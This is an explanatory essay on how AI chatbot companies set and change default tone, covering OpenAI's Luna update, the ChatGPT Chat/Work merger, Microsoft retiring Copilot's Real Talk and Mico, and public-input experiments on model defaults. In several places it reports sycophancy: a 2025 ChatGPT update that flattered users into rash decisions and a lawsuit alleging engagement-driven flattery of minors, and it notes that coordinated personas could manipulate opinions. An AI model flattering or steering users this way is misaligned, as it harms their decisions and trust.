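A user's plan can affect ChatGPT's default tone because different plans run on different models. In August 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was about to become the default for Free and Go users. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October, OpenAI again split the models by plan, with GPT-6 Sol for Plus and above and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go.

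The 29 October update to Luna changed its tone and was meant to make answers shorter and less flattering, so people on the cheaper plans got the change without being asked. Signed-in users who missed the old tone could ask for it in custom instructions or pay for a plan with a different model.

OpenAI published some test results for the new version in an addendum to its technical report on Luna. Infobae gives these figures:

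| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

HealthBench and MentalHealthBench are OpenAI's own sets of questions about physical and mental health, and higher scores are better. Answers became about 12 per cent shorter, and every health score fell. The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how much they rose.

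Some of these differences are small, but the fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. The new version's score has a standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, of about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the 3-point fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which would be unusual if nothing had changed.

The change of tone may not have caused the decline, because the two versions may differ in other ways. Shorter answers also have less room for the details that health questions often need. Losing the compliments seems a less likely cause, since the cold models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained mostly kept their accuracy. OpenAI could separate the effects of length and flattery by testing a version that flattered less but gave answers as long as before.

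OpenAI published evidence of this change's drawbacks but little about its benefits. According to Infobae, the technology site Mixed observed that the company's note contained no sample conversations and no comparison of how much the new version flattered users. Users therefore can't tell whether the assistant is much less likely to endorse a bad decision or has merely stopped calling their questions excellent. Most would probably accept a small loss in accuracy for the first improvement, but not for the second.

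OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why it left the paying subscribers' main model alone. Perhaps Luna flattered people more than Sol did. Shorter answers are also cheaper to produce, which matters most when users pay little or nothing. OpenAI was under legal pressure too. According to Tom's Guide, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had sued the company two weeks earlier, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT especially sycophantic in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform. But the lawsuit doesn't obviously justify changing the model for only one group, since flattery can lead subscribers into mistakes just as easily.

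Unlike the removal of GPT-4o, this change gave many people what they had long asked for, and it may well have been an improvement for most of them. But OpenAI introduced the new tone as a single default for everyone on the cheaper plans, on the same day it published a Model Spec under which style should depend more on each person's preferences.

### Merging Chat and Work

In November 2026, OpenAI began testing a version of ChatGPT that combines two tabs, Chat for conversation and Work for tasks. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026) describes a trial with a limited group of Pro subscribers and plans to extend the shared usage limits to more people in December. These reports contain no sign that the wider rollout had begun.

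ChatGPT's tone is noticeably different in the Work and Chat tabs. When TechRadar's reporter asked "How are you?" in Work, ChatGPT said it was doing well and that it was good to hear from him. In Chat, it added a smiley, joked about what the world of AI might bring them that Monday, and asked how he was.

One early tester wrote on Reddit that every bit of the personality they had "worked hard to craft" was gone, and that ChatGPT now kept offering them options to choose from. Another person complained on X that the new model was no good for people who wanted a conversational partner. The reporter had trouble finding anyone who liked the upgrade. But these are anecdotes, and people who are satisfied with an update rarely post about it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI dropped the Reddit user's settings or kept them and switched the user to a model that responds to the same instructions in a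 more businesslike way. The second would be harder for users to prove, because the settings page would look the same.

OpenAI handled this change better than the launch of GPT-5. It emailed users beforehand, started with a small group, and invited feedback. Testers could also get something like the old experience by choosing "Latest" in the model menu, though TechRadar couldn't tell whether that option would last.

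The merger also made conversations and work tasks count towards the same usage limit, except those with the fast Instant model, which remains unlimited. A subscriber who likes a slower model's style could therefore use up her allowance on spreadsheets and have to chat with Instant instead. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it didn't expect most subscribers to run into limits more often. An ordinary product reason for the merger is that people can move from a casual question to a complicated task without changing tabs. Anthropic had combined its chat and work products two months earlier.

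### Copilot loses the mode that argued back

Microsoft withdrew a Copilot mode called Real Talk, which could disagree with users and challenge their ideas, something ChatGPT's menu doesn't offer. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026) reports that Microsoft ended the mode in early March 2026, within months of its launch. Microsoft archived existing Real Talk conversations, and users could no longer start new ones.

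Microsoft told Windows Latest that Real Talk "was always an experiment" and that it would apply what it had learned to Copilot more broadly. That could benefit all users, including those who would never think to turn on a special mode, if it makes the ordinary assistant more willing to disagree. But the statement contains no commitment that users could check.

Individual users could do little to get a withdrawn style back. Round Cat Rawlins (2026) asked for Copilot's Real Talk mode to be restored in a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*. Rawlins praised the mode for admitting what it didn't know and for pointing out flaws in an argument without being patronising. A moderator replied the next day that forum staff had no authority to change the product. This is only one post, so it can't show how many people missed the mode.

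According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, Mico, an animated character that reacted during voice conversations, would begin to disappear from them on 18 August 2026 and move to a learning feature. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had introduced it as part of a Copilot that "shows up with warmth, personality and even an appearance". GeekWire's *Farewell Mico* reports that Microsoft had hoped warmth and personality would win users from ChatGPT, but that they didn't. In March Microsoft put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot, and in July he told his organisation to focus on "real work".

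Mico was part of Microsoft's strategy one year and had no place in it the next, because the company had changed its mind about what Copilot was for. Nobody in this account claims that Mico did any harm. Changes in strategy may threaten people's chosen styles more often than safety concerns do, since companies revise their strategies all the time.

### How secure is a chosen style?

OpenAI now tends to give more notice when it retires a model. In 2026, it gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice, then in May gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. On 10 November, OpenAI announced in its Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), that it would retire two older versions of ChatGPT's spoken voice on 11 December, 31 days later. It again cited usage, saying that almost everyone who talked to ChatGPT was already using the newer version.

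OpenAI has made no similar improvement for changes to the default tone, which it typically announces on the day they begin. This seems backwards if notice is meant to protect as many people as possible. Retiring GPT-4o affected the small fraction of users who still selected it, while a new default reaches everyone who hasn't chosen something else, and often many who have. In May 2025, after the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", although it may regard tone adjustments as routine maintenance, and most of them probably are.

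OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after enough people complained in public, and protest probably also sped up the reversal in April of that year. But users had no right to the old style, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o again when it decided that too few people were using it. The August protest gave GPT-4o's users more time with the model but left them as dependent on the company's permission as before, which is the condition that Pettit calls domination.

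These cases also make protest look more effective than it is, because they are the ones journalists noticed. A small change that irritated 50,000 people in different ways might never produce a headline or a popular Reddit thread. Protest also favours people who are good at it. Users who wanted a warmer GPT-5 may have been right about what most people liked, but OpenAI would have heard from them either way. Users content with the cooler version had no reason to post. Paying also helped, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to subscribers and let business customers keep it longest.

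Companies have a strong case for being able to withdraw a style. Keeping an old model available takes hardware and staff time that could go to the models most people use. Some styles should also be withdrawn quickly. If users had had a right to keep any version of ChatGPT, some could have kept the flattering one from April 2025, which encouraged rash decisions. And a company that could never change its default couldn't fix its early mistakes, including many that its users wanted fixed.

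These reasons support letting OpenAI make changes, but it could still promise users notice, as long as it could make an exception for harmful behaviour and explained publicly when it did. OpenAI has done most of this before. For example, it gave o3's users 90 days' notice, and it published a detailed explanation within a week of withdrawing the flattering update. A promise would let users rely on it doing so again.

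The cost of keeping an old default available depends on how the company changed it. If OpenAI has only rewritten a system prompt, it could leave the old text on the menu for a month at very little expense. If it has retrained the model, it would have to run both versions, which would be expensive for every minor update but seems reasonable for a change that OpenAI expects users to notice.

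## Trials of giving the public a say over the default

Advance notice of a change and a menu of settings both leave people without a say in writing the default. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would look for ways to take public input on defaults, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since tested ways to collect it. These trials mainly concerned values, so they are only indirect evidence about taste.

### OpenAI asks a thousand people to rank answers

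In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of an exercise it called collective alignment. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI wrote that "the defaults of a model are powerful" and that it wanted the public to help shape them.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, participants saw four answers, three reflecting different opinions about how to respond and one from GPT-4o. They ranked the answers, gave reasons, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

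OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random choice would have scored 50 per cent. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model might therefore have agreed with people even where the Spec was vague, so the figure may overstate support for the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

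OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. Sometimes a model proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Other times a researcher read the responses and wrote a proposal, and a model checked it against the reasons people had given. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI changed its guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

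OpenAI used the participants' judgments as evidence but made the decisions itself, which it had good reasons to do on some subjects. For example, people judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation could help somebody manipulate voters on a large scale. It is hard to think of a similar danger in letting the public decide how often ChatGPT jokes. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its chain of command. Style ranked near the bottom, so it should have been one of the easiest things to open to the public.

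But OpenAI didn't ask about style. Some people may have preferred an answer because it was shorter or kinder, but their rankings also reflect what they thought of its content, and the two can't be separated. The process ends in amendments to the Spec, and OpenAI deleted most of the Spec's guidance on style in October 2026, so a repeat of the exercise would have less of that guidance to amend.

OpenAI had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. In March 2026, it said it was investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment", which is encouraging but not a specific commitment. It has also suggested that future work could produce several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. For style, this might mean offering a terse default and a chatty one, and someone would have to decide which users start with each.

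### Rules written by 1,002 Americans

An earlier experiment gave participants more control over the wording. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but they screened out people who hadn't recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

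The researchers supplied 21 sample rules to start. After voting on at least 30 rules, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and requests that this kind of training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

To combine the votes, the researchers used software to sort participants by opinion into two groups. For each rule, they estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two numbers. A rule that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other supported would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off fell there only because the researchers kept the highest-scoring rules until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude.

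None of the sample rules mentioned length, humour or formatting, but participants brought up style anyway. The resulting public constitution includes rules that the model should choose the answer that is "most friendly", and the one that is easiest to understand and gives clear, concise information.

Their wishes changed somewhat when they were turned into rules for the model. Huang and colleagues rewrote "AI should be respectful", for example, as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This wording suits a training method in which a model compares answers. It works well for avoiding harm, since less harm is usually better, but less well for friendliness, because someone who wants a friendly assistant may not want the friendliest one possible. The researchers also left the model to balance conflicting rules, such as being friendly and being objective. That is a lot to leave to the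 model, given later evidence that training for warmth can make answers less accurate.

The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Its tone also differed slightly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public model was also less polite and deferential on such questions, perhaps because its constitution put less emphasis on avoiding condescending or accusatory replies. The researchers designed these prompts to bring out differences, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would notice any.

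Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The rule about friendliness may therefore have made the model much friendlier or hardly affected it. The vote also shaped a research model and didn't determine how Claude would sound.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair, because neither number in the multiplication can exceed 1. A rule therefore needed at least 72.3 per cent support in both groups, and the larger group couldn't simply outvote the smaller. But the method protects only the groups that the software finds. People who want solemn answers would have no veto if they made up 5 per cent of each group.

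### When half want jokes and half want none

Differences of taste are hard to combine even when everybody votes. Suppose an assistant has 100 users. Fifty want no jokes, and fifty want jokes in eight out of ten answers. Each user is satisfied if the number of answers with jokes, out of every ten, is within two of the number they want.

A vote between the two styles ends in a tie, and a coin toss rules out jokes, which satisfies half the users. Averaging the two preferences gives four jokes in ten answers, which satisfies nobody. A menu satisfies everyone if everyone uses it. The last two rows of the table show what happens if only one in five dissatisfied users changes the setting.

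| Method | Answers with jokes, out of ten | Satisfied users, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, with a coin toss | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 4 | 0 |
| Menu that everyone uses | 0 or 8, as each prefers | 100 |
| Default set by vote, with a little-used menu | 0 unless changed | 60 |
| Default set by average, with a little-used menu | 4 unless changed | 20 |

The menu helps in every case, but the choice of default still makes a difference of 40 users. Presets therefore don't remove the need for a good way to choose the default.

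The average does badly here because of how the example defines satisfaction. If annoyance instead grows with the square of the distance from what a person wants, the average produces 100 × 4² = 1,600 units of annoyance and the vote produces 50 × 8² = 3,200, so the average is better. Room temperature may work like this, since most people can put up with a degree or two either way, and answer length might too. Jokes seem different, because a single one can spoil an answer for someone who wanted none, and an occasional one may not do much for someone who wanted banter. A company could test this by having people rate answers at several settings.

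Huang and colleagues' method wouldn't settle the matter either. If 90 per cent of the joke-lovers and 10 per cent of the others agreed that "the AI should make jokes", the rule would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A rule against jokes could score the same. Both would miss the cut-off and be left out of the constitution, so the model would keep whatever habit it had learned from its other training. The method is good at finding faults that nearly everyone dislikes, but the company still has to decide where tastes differ and no view is wrong.

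Training on pooled ratings has a similar problem. Many such methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. Training favours neither funny nor serious answers if people are evenly split, because both get the same score. But if 55% prefer jokes, funny answers score higher, and training may push the model towards jokes for everybody.

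### Voters can choose only what they are shown

The Community Alignment project, run mostly by researchers at Meta, studied how much people's preferences vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four short answers to each. Three expressed different values, such as religious tradition or individual choice, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

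The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of the preferences people had shown.

That figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, where random picking would give 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the Llama answer usually expressed the same values as one of the others, which would have skewed the results. They report that a substantial share of people in every country still preferred the less common values with those choices included. But the finding about narrow models needs to be read alongside the default's popularity, because a default can be the most popular option and still fail to suit many people.

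The survey didn't ask about style. The prompts behind the four answers all requested two or three sentences, so the results can't show whether people wanted longer answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on things other than values, and some may have chosen the Llama answer because it was better written.

On these everyday requests, preferences varied a lot within each country but little between countries. If taste follows the same pattern, giving France and Brazil different defaults might help less than one would expect. Taste may not vary the way values do, but this finding is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's idea that the right style depends on language and culture.

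The result of a vote on style may also depend on which answers people are shown. Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several answers independently and asking people to choose. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers this way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. In one test, they trained a small Llama model to prefer traditional answers. It beat the original model on that measure 49 per cent of the time when trained on the independently sampled sets, which is no better than chance, and 81 per cent of the time when trained on the more varied ones.

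The same could happen with tone. If all four answers are cheerful, the ratings can't show that some people want solemn ones, however many people vote. Developers could fix this fairly easily by asking for four answers in clearly different styles.

The project also produced a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The instructions told annotators to follow their own opinions, and they explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. Searching those explanations for remarks about tone would be a cheap way to learn about taste. But the annotators have no say in what Meta or anyone else does with the data.

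A trial about style wouldn't have to cost much. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so an hour with 1,000 people would cost $28,000 to $90,000, plus recruitment and staff. OpenAI could show participants the same conversations in four complete styles, without labels, and promise in advance to adopt the winner or explain publicly why it hadn't. The main risk is that people would choose the style that flatters them most on a first reading, so OpenAI could let them use their chosen style for a month and then ask again.

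### Retraining a published model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can retrain these models to write differently without waiting for the developer to consult the public.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some idea of the cost, although they concerned values rather than voice. Basic retraining on about 4,900 examples took one to four hours, using eight high-end graphics chips for a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 for one with 70 billion. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run would cost $16 to $128. The owner would also need good examples of the style she wanted, and hardware or a paid service to run the model afterwards.

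It also takes some skill. During more advanced training, one of the researchers' models broke down and started counting upwards or repeating itself, and others learned to answer "no" to almost everything. The researchers had to adjust the settings to prevent this.

Unlike choosing a preset, retraining can change the underlying voice, and the developer can't take back a downloaded copy. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who loved it could have kept it running for as long as they paid for the hardware.

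The main objection is that retraining lets people leave the default but gives them no say in it, which is Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. ChatGPT would sound the same to everyone who stayed. Few people would retrain a model themselves, so most who left would use someone else's version, and a small group would again be setting their style. They would at least have more groups to choose from, but nobody could make every group meet a minimum standard of honesty.

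### Several voices on one screen

Ghosh and colleagues propose keeping the company's assistant but having it answer in several voices. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond to the same question side by side. Their review contains no new experiments, so it can't show how people would use such a product day to day.

The proposal is mainly about disagreement, not taste. Ghosh and colleagues warn that personas with the same values and only "cosmetic" differences in tone could reinforce what the user already thinks. A screen showing Cynical, Friendly and Professional versions of the same advice would be close to the design they want to avoid.

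Such a screen could still be useful for style. In the example about jokes, showing a funny answer beside a plain one would give all 100 users something they liked without anyone having to find a setting. It would also help people who can't describe their taste, because they could just pick the answer they prefer. An assistant might show the screen once a month, or when a user seems unhappy, and then go back to a single answer.

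Reading four answers every time would be tiring. At 200 words each, they come to 800 words, and the company has to pay to generate them. Ghosh and colleagues call their proposal relatively cheap, but they accept that the extra mental effort could put some people off. That effort is hardly worthwhile for a question about how long to boil an egg, though it might be for a decision about changing jobs.

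The bigger difficulty is deciding who chooses the personas. Ghosh and colleagues say that if users choose, they may pick only the kinds of disagreement they find comfortable. If the system suggests a set, someone has to decide what sort of problem the user has and which voices suit it. A community of users could develop sets together, as online gamers do with the roles in a team, but this would need a user base and tools that don't exist yet.

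Giving an assistant several voices can also make it more influential. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. If a company designed four personas to lead users to the same conclusion, users might trust that conclusion more because it seemed to come from four separate sources.

For taste, the more likely problem is that the personas would sound too similar. The same model would typically write all of them, and its habits could show up in each, as may already happen with ChatGPT's presets.
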